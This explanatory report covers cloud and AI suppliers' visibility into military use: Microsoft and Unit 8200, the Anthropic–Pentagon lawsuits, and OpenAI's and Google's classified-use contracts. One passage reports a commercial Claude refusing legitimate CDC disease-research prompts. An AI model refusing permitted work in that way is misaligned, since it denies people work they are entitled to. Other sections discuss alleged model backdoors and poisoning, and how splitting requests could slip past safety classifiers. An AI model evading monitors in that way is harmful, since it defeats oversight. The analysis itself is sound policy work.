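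The interviews may also have been less informative than one would expect from their number. According to +972 Magazine's source, some engineers on the project were veterans of Unit 8200. Employees with Israeli security clearances may have believed they could not legally tell the company what they knew, and others may not have wanted to.

Microsoft has not publicly blamed its Israeli staff, but in May 2026 news outlets reported that the head of its Israeli business had left. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the departure as a sign of accountability in a post on its Deeplinks blog, *Microsoft Took a Step Toward Human Rights Accountability* (2026). It also complained that outsiders had to infer the departure's link to the investigation.

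### The cut-off and the movement of the data

Microsoft announced on 25 September that it had disabled certain subscriptions and services, including some cloud storage and AI services, used by a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. The company did not name the unit, but press reports identified it as Unit 8200.

In June 2026 Microsoft was still supplying the ministry with software, professional services, Azure and AI services, including translation, and was helping to protect Israel's networks from attack. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) described Microsoft as still a key supplier to the IDF. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft employees, called the decision unprecedented. It added that Microsoft had disabled "only a small subset of services" to one unit, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

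By then, the unit had had seven weeks to move its data since The Guardian's first report. Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers* cited a Guardian report that the unit had quickly moved the archive out of the Netherlands, reportedly to Amazon Web Services. On the day of the cut-off, SiliconANGLE described the move to Amazon as still planned. The sources agree more on the unit's intention to move the archive to Amazon than on how much of it arrived, or when.

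According to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025), a complaint to Ireland's data protection regulator alleges that the transfer to Israel began the day after The Guardian's report. It also alleges that Microsoft helped by greatly raising the storage quotas that limited how much data the ministry could move at a time. The complainants submitted whistleblowers' screenshots of an internal Microsoft system.

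Such limits matter for an archive of this size because moving 11,500 terabytes takes about 11 days at 100 gigabits a second and about 15 weeks at 10. A request to raise a quota may be routine, so the screenshots, even if authentic, would not prove that the staff involved knew what was in the files. But the screenshots do concern the kind of business record that Covington could examine. In its summary, Microsoft cites only "public reporting" for the ministry's apparent plan to move the data to a competitor, although Microsoft's own meters would normally have recorded how much data left, if perhaps not where it ended up.

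Israeli military officials told reporters that they had expected the cut-off and backed up the data, and that losing access had not damaged the IDF's operational capabilities. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025), a legal analysis, repeats these assurances. The officials had an obvious reason to play down the loss. Israel Hayom reported that the unit had lost large-scale processing and AI analysis tools, and that changing provider would take time.

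One later report suggests that the backup was incomplete. In October 2026 The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported that the cut-off had complicated the American prosecution of a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the 7 October attack. It cited a document in which a representative of the Shin Bet security service told the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to access the original recordings of the defendant's calls since September 2025. The defendant wanted the court to stop the authentication of six copies. This account is unconfirmed and depends on one news site's description of court papers. The site noted that the court had not ruled the copies inadmissible.

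If the archive did go to Amazon under Nimbus, Amazon is not allowed to suspend the service, according to the leaked terms. Microsoft could stop hosting the archive but not end the surveillance. The unit probably lost money and some of its tools in the cut-off, and its data may now be with a provider less able to act on a future complaint.

### The June 2026 measures

Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry and five measures on 4 June 2026. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, described the measures as tighter human rights controls on work with national security agencies. The measures can be tested against the Unit 8200 case.

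| Measure | How it might have helped with Unit 8200 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger review before national-security contracts | Reviewers could have asked in 2021 what the unit wanted to store | The customer describes its own plans and can later change them |
| Closer oversight of security clearances outside the United States | Staff might have known what they were free to tell the company | Local secrecy laws still apply |
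| Periodic reviews of policies and how they apply | The start of the war could have prompted a fresh look at existing work | New information has to reach the reviewers |
| More guidance for employees on acceptable use | An engineer who heard about the audio files might have raised the matter | Staff who support the project may stay silent |
| A new channel for employees' concerns, anonymous if they wish | Staff could have gone around their local managers | Somebody has to know enough to report, and be willing to |

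None of the measures commits Microsoft to inspecting how customers use its services. Microsoft did not promise to monitor sensitive accounts, audit military customers or require them to confirm regularly what they are doing. The third measure comes closest, as Microsoft says it will follow the "evolving scope of work", re-examine what triggers extra checks and clarify how staff should escalate concerns.

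The measures are still reasonably well targeted, because the second review succeeded without reading customer content. The useful evidence was in staff messages and accounts, and employees are most likely to notice a similar case in the future. The new reporting channel was already open before the June announcement. It could work well in an office where people disagree about a project, but much less well in a small, security-cleared team whose members all support it.

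Microsoft could go further without breaking its privacy promises by using its own sales forecasts as a warning. Internal documents from 2023 estimated that the partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, and noted that the unit's leaders hoped to increase their stored data tenfold. Someone at Microsoft had therefore noticed the expected growth and saw it as good for business. Microsoft could require a human rights review whenever an intelligence customer is expected to grow this much, and it would need only the forecast to apply that rule.

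### Critics and the case for restraint

The critics' simplest complaint is that Microsoft has disclosed too little. When Microsoft announced the second review, it promised to publish the factual findings once the work was complete. The findings in the June 2026 summary take up about a paragraph and largely repeat what Smith had said nine months earlier. Deeplinks objected in May that the company had not explained exactly which services it had suspended. On 7 December 2026 a coalition of legal groups again demanded the full findings, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). Microsoft could publish much more about its own conduct, such as who approved the project and what the first review examined, without revealing customer content.

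Critics also want a wider investigation. Amnesty International (2025) welcomed the cut-off but asked Microsoft to examine all its contracts with Israel involving surveillance, AI and related equipment. The legal groups want an independent investigator to do this. The second review began with allegations about one unit, so the lack of a similar finding about other units is only weak evidence that they did nothing similar. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) argues that years of reporting on Israel's occupation had already given the company ample reason for closer checks. This criticism applies even if Microsoft could not see the recordings, because a customer's record and type of work are known before it uploads anything.

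Smith defends not reading customer content on the grounds that customers have to be able to trust the service. Hospitals, banks and governments use the same cloud, and many would reconsider using it if Microsoft opened files whenever a newspaper made a serious allegation. In this case, inspecting the content would also have meant Microsoft's staff or lawyers listening to Palestinians' private calls, further intruding on the people the policy is meant to protect. The company found enough evidence to act without inspecting the content.

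Berger argues that a private firm must be extremely careful before cutting off a security agency whose infrastructure depends on it, and that agencies may stop relying on foreign companies if cut-offs become common. It is also unclear how far a company's restrictions should extend. If Microsoft objects to a surveillance programme, it might also have to worry about the analysts' use of Word, Excel and Windows. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told the Associated Press in May 2025 that Microsoft's position was like that of a tank manufacturer telling a country how it may use the tanks it buys.

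Yet Berger does not conclude that companies should stay out of such decisions. A cloud company may be the only effective outside check, because courts tend to defer to governments on security and an intelligence service under pressure after a failure is unlikely to restrain itself. Berger proposes that companies publish clear rules in advance. That seems right, but it would not have solved the problem in 2025, when Microsoft failed to notice a use that it said its rules already forbade.

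### The complaint to the Dutch regulator

In a complaint that became public on 7 December 2026, The Rights Forum, a Dutch advocacy group, and Ekō, a corporate watchdog, asked the Dutch Data Protection Authority to investigate Microsoft over Al Munasseq, an Israeli military app through which Palestinians apply for permits to travel, work or get medical care. i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) says the groups submitted internal Microsoft documents from a whistleblower, which link the app to data held at Microsoft's site in Middenmeer, in the Netherlands.

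The central evidence is a set of technical logs reviewed by Amnesty International's Security Lab. The lab concluded that Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands processes requests that refer to many of the app's functions, including monitoring and authentication. According to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*, the groups say these functions include a check in which permit holders send a selfie with their location to prove that they have returned to the West Bank. The groups also say the app's permissions could allow round-the-clock tracking, but they do not claim to have proven that this happens.

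If the logs are genuine, they are fairly strong evidence that parts of the app run on Microsoft's machines. They are weaker evidence of what Israeli officials do with the information, and they cannot establish whether the processing is lawful. The function names, like the tags and folder names that can end up in AWS's logs, may reveal part of a program's purpose, but only if an employee reads the logs and recognises what the names mean.

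Microsoft told Anadolu that it takes the allegations seriously, will answer regulators' questions, and does not monitor customer workloads "for data protection reasons". Like AWS's statement about visibility, this last claim is too broad, because Microsoft does monitor some AI services for abuse, but it is consistent with how the company handled the Unit 8200 case. Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026) reported that the Israeli defence ministry unit that operates the app calls it "entirely voluntary" and says people can get the same services in other ways. The rights groups say Palestinians have to use it.

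According to +972 Magazine, an Israeli Justice Ministry opinion had already warned in 2022 that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. The Dutch complaint relies on data protection law instead.

Slow progress in Ireland suggests an answer may take a while. The Irish regulator confirmed in December 2025 that it was assessing the complaint about surveillance data, according to Al-Monitor's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025). A year later, the regulator was still waiting for Microsoft to answer questions about parts of Al Munasseq hosted in Irish data centres.

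## Court findings and contracts on AI models in classified US military networks

Microsoft's critics have had to rely largely on the company's own account of what it could see. A US lawsuit has produced sworn statements on the same question, which the opposing side had strong reason to challenge. The case concerns the Department of Defense's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, accused Anthropic of having dangerous power over Claude on military networks. Anthropic responded that it could neither see nor stop what the military did with the model.

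On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Summary judgment decides a claim without a trial, and a court may grant it only if the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about the facts that matter.

### What Anthropic could see and stop

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's role in the deployment ends when it delivers the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor.

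The commercial version of Claude has three protections. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs live safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and makes users accept a usage policy. Claude Gov has only a limited monitoring tool in place of the live safeguards. The tool records risk scores for prompts, but it cannot intervene or affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot read the prompts or the scores.

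Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and launches a strike without a human decision. Judge Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit". She found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

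Software was already assigning risk scores to the prompts, which suggests that the obstacle was access rather than technology. Those who can read the scores presumably work for the Pentagon or one of its contractors, the parties that the usage policy is meant to restrain.

These facts come mostly from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had an interest in appearing powerless, because the government was accusing it of being able to sabotage military systems. But the Pentagon controls the networks, tests the models and had begun auditing its Anthropic software for malicious changes. It had much to gain by showing that Anthropic had hidden access, but offered no evidence of it. The findings are therefore more reliable than a company's press statement, though the court did not examine the systems itself.

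### How the claim of backdoor access collapsed

The lawsuit grew out of a contract negotiation. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it had to accept an all-lawful-uses clause, which lets a government customer use a product for anything the law permits. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself.

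On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, then directed his department to designate the company a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, set out the official justification in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, the next business day.

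Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if it felt that the military had crossed the company's red lines. Claude might also "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data. According to Michael, the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors (concealed ways for the supplier to get into the system).

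Judge Lin found nothing in the administrative record, the documents an agency submits to justify a decision, that described even in outline how Anthropic could get into a deployed model. According to Anthropic's evidence, a deployed model is static, so it cannot degrade or change by itself, and the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers then test the replacement with prompts that imitate real tasks, and nobody can deploy it until it has been approved.

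The government's position changed during the case. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were telling the court that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version.

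That is a more serious worry than the original one. Testing can miss behaviour that appears only on rare prompts, and nobody can fully predict what an AI model will do by reading its weights. But the worry applies to every supplier of such models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" AI. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new version. Judge Lin found that the only remaining factor unique to Anthropic was "trust", which the Pentagon said it had lost because of the company's conduct during the negotiations and in the press.

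The actions of Hegseth and of Michael himself made the fear of sabotage hard to believe. Three days before the designation was announced, Hegseth threatened to use a law to compel Anthropic to keep supplying Claude. On 4 March, two days after the date on the memorandum, Michael wrote in an email to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a new contract, "I think we are very close here." Judge Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, but noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

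The memorandum's other complaints reveal more than the backdoor claim about what Anthropic could see of the military's activities. Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that the company's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic apparently saw this as flexibility. Through such calls, the company would also have learned what the military was about to do, which it could not learn from any technical system.

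Michael also objected that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. An Anthropic executive had raised the matter with a software company that supports military operations. The record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else. Anthropic did not act to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Cloud providers normally follow up a suspicion by asking about it, as Microsoft did with Israel's defence ministry, but in this dispute the executive's question became part of the case for treating Anthropic as a threat.

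### The opposite ruling in Washington

Anthropic had to bring a second case in Washington because the Pentagon had also acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit may review decisions under that law. The court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

The two laws define a supply chain risk differently. The law before Judge Lin covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She reasoned that it targets covert acts, not a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" will do this or "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation to deny, disrupt or manipulate its use. A company that is not an adversary can more easily fit that definition.

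Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion focused on the model itself. He wrote that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the overseas operation had then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Before delivering a model, a developer can train it to refuse certain requests, and it will keep refusing them without a backdoor, even on a network the developer cannot reach.

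Refusal training thus lets a developer restrict how a model is used without seeing that use, but the control is crude. The model responds to the wording of a request and usually cannot check who is asking or with what authority. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, even though disease research is its job. The California order treats this as a fault that Anthropic promptly worked to fix, and notes that the agency was not using Claude Gov. Training also cannot reliably enforce a contract term such as the ban on mass surveillance, because a request to match two lists of names looks much the same whether or not it is part of a surveillance programme.

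Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The litigation is unfinished. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it.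 Morse based this prediction on only three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed an earlier temporary injunction, and both sides asked the appeals court there to wait for the D.C. ruling.

For now, Judge Lin's decision removes the government-wide ban and the broad boycott, while the D.C. ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain. The courts disagree about what the law lets the Pentagon do, but apparently not about whether Anthropic could watch or switch off a deployed model. Anthropic relied on the same facts in the D.C. case, where, according to Axios' *Anthropic*, it told the court in April that it had no visibility into the deployed technology, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch".

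### OpenAI's claim that it can verify its red lines

On the day of Trump's order, OpenAI reached its own agreement to supply models for classified work. The next day, it announced the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and claimed they contained more guardrails than those for any earlier classified deployment, including Anthropic's. OpenAI named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as those made by "social credit" systems that rate citizens.

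The company criticised competitors for relying mainly on usage policies in national-security work. The facts later established in the California case show that this was a fair description of Claude Gov. OpenAI's arrangement, as it describes it, has several further parts:

- The models run only in the cloud and not on edge devices, meaning computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone.
- OpenAI runs and updates a safety stack, which is the set of classifiers, filters and refusal training that an AI company operates with its model.
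- OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".
- The contract restricts surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated decisions.

OpenAI says the deployment will enable it to "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". If the arrangement works as described, it is an advance on Claude Gov, because prompts have to pass through software that OpenAI controls. OpenAI can block prompts there and improve a classifier without training a new model. However, blocking some prompts is much easier than verifying that nobody has crossed a red line.

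The published contract terms are hard for a classifier to apply. They forbid the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and they prohibit "deliberate" tracking, including with personal data bought from companies. Suppose an analyst uploads a table of phone locations and asks which devices spent the night at one address and later visited another. Coordinates in Ohio would strongly suggest domestic surveillance, but the phones might belong to foreign agents whom a court has allowed the government to track, or to soldiers on an exercise. If the table uses codes instead of place names, the text doesn't even show that the phones were in Ohio. Whether the terms prohibit the request depends on whose phones they are and why the analyst wants to know, which a classifier can't determine from the text alone.

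A classifier could still catch an analyst who openly asks for a list of Americans at a protest. It would probably be worse at detecting a programme that splits the work into thousands of routine requests, and because violations are presumably rare, most of its alarms would be false. Someone has to investigate those alarms, and OpenAI has not said publicly who receives them. A cleared OpenAI researcher might read an alert but, like Google's cleared team in Israel, be forbidden to describe it to the executives who would decide how to respond. Being "in the loop" might mean anything from reviewing every serious alert to occasionally advising on the software.

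OpenAI says fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, so a cloud-only deployment rules them out. This is plausible for a drone that has to keep working when its radio link is jammed. But a model in a data centre can influence an attack earlier, by summarising intelligence reports, comparing photographs and ranking possible targets. An officer then approves the list, and an ordinary missile flies to the coordinates. The cloud-only rule does not prevent this, and the contract appears to allow it.

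Under OpenAI's contract, the AI system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This clause protects against breaches of existing rules but adds no limit of OpenAI's own. It also cannot guarantee that a person reviews a target carefully before approving it. An officer with three minutes for each target may enter the same approval as one with three hours, and only people present would know how much time each had.

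OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this. It cites the directive on autonomous weapons by its exact date, but elsewhere it requires compliance with "applicable law", which would ordinarily include new law. An update of 2 March added the clauses on intentional surveillance. OpenAI also reported an assurance that intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. This assurance is useful because a supplier can check whether an agency has an account more easily than it can judge the purpose of a search.

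OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violated it, as with any contract. To do so, it would have to discover a violation and be confident enough in its reading of the contract to withdraw a system from the military, possibly during a war. It would also know what happened to Anthropic for merely refusing a clause. Using its safety stack to block individual requests would be less drastic, but the published contract language does not mention the stack, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon has accepted that OpenAI may block requests the Pentagon considers lawful.

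In an internal message, which The Information published and Judge Lin later summarised, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". Amodei runs a competitor and had lost the contract that day, so his criticism is weak evidence about OpenAI's system. OpenAI's description of its own safeguards is also weak evidence because no independent test of them is public.

The agreement also makes the Pentagon's case against Anthropic look odd. In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael called Anthropic a threat partly because it might change Claude's behaviour during an operation, although Anthropic had no way to do this. Three days earlier, the Pentagon had accepted OpenAI as a supplier, and OpenAI claims to run and update the safeguards on a live system. Pentagon officials may have cared more about the all-lawful-uses clause, which OpenAI accepted, than about technical access. They may also have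 understood OpenAI's powers to be narrower than its announcement implies.

### Google's agreement and its employees' objection

Google followed in April 2026. The Information reported that its agreement allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It reportedly gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions and requires the company to help adjust safety settings at the government's request.

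Hundreds of Google employees had asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to refuse classified work because Google would be unable to see or stop harmful uses on air-gapped networks. They were right about remote monitoring, since such networks have no connection to the company. But refusing all classified work would also end uses that few of them would presumably mind, such as translating manuals or finding flaws in military software.

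| | Anthropic, Claude Gov | OpenAI, February 2026 | Google, April 2026, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Whatever the usage policy allows; no mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, with clauses on surveillance, weapons and automated decisions | Any lawful government purpose, with a statement of uses that are not intended |
| Safeguards on the live system | A tool that scores prompts but cannot intervene | A safety stack that OpenAI says it runs and updates | Safety settings that Google must help adjust on request |
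| Who receives alerts | Not Anthropic | Not public | Not public |
| Supplier's power after delivery | Can withhold new models but not alter or stop the one in use | Can update classifiers and terminate the contract, by OpenAI's account | No right to veto lawful operational decisions |

### The school strike in Minab

The consequences of this lack of visibility became clearer in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the day after the order against Anthropic. The Pentagon was still using Claude because Hegseth's directive allowed up to six months to replace it. Maven, a targeting system supplied by Palantir, reportedly ran Claude at the time and helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran.

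In June, according to The Next Web, Amodei said that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike, and that a human makes the final decision. The undisputed facts in the California case make it likely that he would not know. Anthropic could not read the military's prompts or the risk scores. The contractor dealt with the military users, so Anthropic could probably learn little about a particular strike from its own emails and invoices.

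The cause of the strike remains unclear. Newsweek reported in November that press accounts citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Claude might have summarised an old report that listed the school as a military building, or it might have had nothing to do with the target. The Pentagon and its contractors presumably hold the logs that could help settle the question.

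Even if Claude did help select the school, Anthropic's policy may not have forbidden it, because the policy banned lethal autonomous warfare and a strike that a human approved is not fully autonomous. Seeing how Claude performed would still matter to Anthropic, which had justified its weapons ban by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough. A developer that never learns how its model performed in a disaster has a poor basis for judging when the model has become reliable.

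### The Pentagon's case against a supplier's veto

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department would not promise Anthropic this in a contract because, its officials said, limits on military action should come from the law and from elected leaders. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

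The argument has some force. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can ban a kind of surveillance, but neither voters nor soldiers choose the chief executive of an AI company. A supplier also knows less than commanders about what is happening in a war. If each of the dozens of firms behind a military system added its own moral conditions, officers might have to consult several legal departments before using it. A model that refuses an unusual but lawful request at a bad moment could also get people killed. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to the Pentagon's version of this last concern.

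It is weaker as a reason for punishing a supplier that refuses in advance. Anthropic stated its two conditions openly and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another product. A supplier that accepts every condition and then fails soldiers puts them in more danger than one that declines the job. The "operational veto" that Michael described in the memorandum also gave Anthropic little power in practice. Anthropic had only a sentence in a contract and could neither detect nor stop a breach. It could only have sued or refused to supply the next model.

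A contract clause that permits all lawful uses assumes that the law is clear and enforced, but classified programmes can run for years before a court reviews them. Anthropic also objected that the law permits too much surveillance, because AI can combine scattered, legally obtained records into a detailed picture of a person's life. The best solution would be for Congress to update the law. Until it does, the clause leaves it mainly to the government's own lawyers to decide which uses are allowed.

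### Monitoring as a security risk

To enforce its red lines on a military network, a supplier would need some access to prompts or alerts, some explanation of their purpose and the ability to limit the service. A security officer would see each of these as a vulnerability. A feed of prompts could reveal the location of troops or the identity of a spy, so a foreign intelligence service would try hard to infiltrate the office that received it. An intruder or an angry employee could also use the supplier's ability to limit the service to block permitted uses.

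The 2018 US law describes the danger in similar terms. It lists "extract data" among the acts that can make a product a supply chain risk, and "surveil, deny, disrupt" among the effects. A monitoring system that the Pentagon had agreed to would presumably not count. But if the Pentagon and the supplier later disagreed about what the contract allowed, the same system could become evidence against the supplier. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, restrictions inside the model and a dispute over one operation were enough evidence of such a risk.

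In the California case, Anthropic's strongest answer to the charge of sabotage was that it could not access the deployed model, see the prompts or switch the model off. It would have had a much harder time in court if it had been able to check whether the Pentagon was keeping its promises. Other suppliers' lawyers will have noticed, and some may advise their clients to know as little as possible about classified use.

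Cleared company staff, as in OpenAI's arrangement, partly solve the problem because the secrets can stay on the network. These staff would need a protected way to report a violation to someone who can act on it. The alerts could also go to a government official outside the chain of command, such as the Pentagon's inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing there. The supplier would learn little or nothing directly, but someone other than the users would review the alerts. For Claude Gov, this would not require new monitoring software, because the risk scores already exist.

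## What the law and privacy promises allow a provider to inspect

An ordinary commercial cloud provider can often look at customer content unless the customer has encrypted it with its own keys, whereas a supplier to a classified military network may have no way of seeing how its product is used. Whether a cloud provider is allowed to look depends on its contracts, data-protection law and, in the United States, the Constitution. Contracts protect the customer, while data-protection law protects the people the data describes, who may never have heard of the provider. The Constitution mainly restrains governments, so it matters when officials want a company to search on their behalf.

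Microsoft cited its privacy commitments when it declined to open the Israeli defence ministry's files. Cloud providers made most such commitments voluntarily, and the commitments allow more checking than the companies' public statements suggest.

### What the contracts promise

In the June 2026 version of its customer agreement, AWS promises not to access or use a customer's content "except as necessary to maintain or provide the Services", or to comply with the law or a binding government order. It also promises not to give the content to any government or third party unless the law requires it, and to tell the customer about such an order where it legally can. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a legal analysis written at Stanford Law School, compares AWS's promises with those of the other two large providers. Microsoft denies its staff access to customer data by default and says it builds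 no backdoors and gives no government its encryption keys. Google's wording is looser and allows it to process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services.

It is unclear whether AWS's exception covers a search for forbidden surveillance. Opening a file to stop an attack on other customers is arguably necessary to provide the service. But AWS can store recordings without knowing whether they come from a call centre or a wiretap. AWS's acceptable-use policy lets the company investigate any suspected violation, but the customer agreement overrides that policy where the two conflict. AWS's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the company may not read a customer's files as part of an investigation.

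The service terms, which override the customer agreement, also let AWS question customers about their content without opening their files. Under the May 2026 version, customers must supply information or materials about their content that AWS reasonably requests "to verify your compliance with the Agreement". AWS could therefore ask an intelligence agency where its recordings came from and under what legal authority it collected them. An agency that refused a reasonable request would be in breach of contract.

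AWS's privacy promise covers customer content, but its service terms exclude resource names, tags and access rules from the definition of that content. An employee who read a folder label naming an interception unit would therefore not break the promise.

AWS does not need proof of a violation before it acts. If it reasonably believes that content breaks the law or its policy, it can disable access to the content two business days after notifying the customer. It can suspend an account immediately if the use could expose AWS or others to liability. It can also end the standard agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. A detailed news report and an evasive answer from the customer could be enough for any of these steps.

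The provider's duty not to look is therefore self-imposed. While the promise stands, a customer could sue AWS for breaking it, although the standard agreement generally caps AWS's liability at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Losing other customers' trust would probably cost AWS far more. But AWS can change the agreement by posting a new version, and providers have already changed their practice where they thought the danger was serious enough. In 2026, for example, they began keeping prompts to the most capable AI models for 30 days.

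Large customers often have privacy promises that are harder for the provider to change. Google (2026) tells cloud customers who have signed a separate offline agreement that its public terms do not apply to them. A ministry with such an agreement may have a privacy clause that Google cannot change without the ministry's consent.

Neither version of the contract helps the people whose recorded calls an agency has stored, because they are not parties to it and AWS has the right, but no obligation, to investigate.

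### Controllers and processors in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) divides responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. An agency that records phone calls and decides whom to search for is the controller, and the cloud provider that stores the calls is normally a processor. If a contractor runs the system for the agency, the contractor is a processor too, and the cloud provider works for the contractor.

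Under the GDPR, a processor may use the data only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or member state law requires otherwise. If a provider opened the recordings to enforce its own policy, the GDPR would treat it as a controller for that search, because the purpose would be its own. The provider would then need its own legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the rights of the people recorded. Intercepted calls also contain a lot of information about health, religion and politics, which is subject to stricter rules. The GDPR therefore makes an unrequested search legally risky but does not ban it outright.

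The contract can reduce this risk by making the search one of the customer's instructions. In its data terms for Cameyo, a service for running desktop programs through a browser, Google has the customer "instruct" it to process data to provide, secure and monitor the service. This is partly a fiction, since Google wrote the instruction and the customer only accepted it. The instruction would probably cover a classifier that looks for malware, but it is a much weaker basis for having a lawyer listen to the calls.

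The GDPR also requires a processor to tell the controller immediately if it believes that an instruction breaks data-protection law. This duty is narrow. A processor does not have to look for violations, and the provider could fulfil the duty by sending a letter to the controller, which in this case is the agency that gave the instruction.

National regulators have much stronger powers. They can order a processor to give them the personal data and information they need for an investigation, and they can restrict or ban the processing. Some of the GDPR's duties apply to a processor established in the EU even if its customer is a foreign government that the regulation doesn't cover. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, has warned that EU territory must not become a "data haven". The Dutch or Irish regulator might therefore be able to inspect what Microsoft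 says it is not allowed to inspect, although a foreign state would probably object that its military data is immune.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosting companies, including cloud storage providers, to monitor what they store or search for illegal activity. A host is not liable for illegal material it does not know about, but it loses this protection if it learns of the material and fails to act quickly. A sufficiently precise complaint can give it that knowledge. A host must also alert the authorities if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

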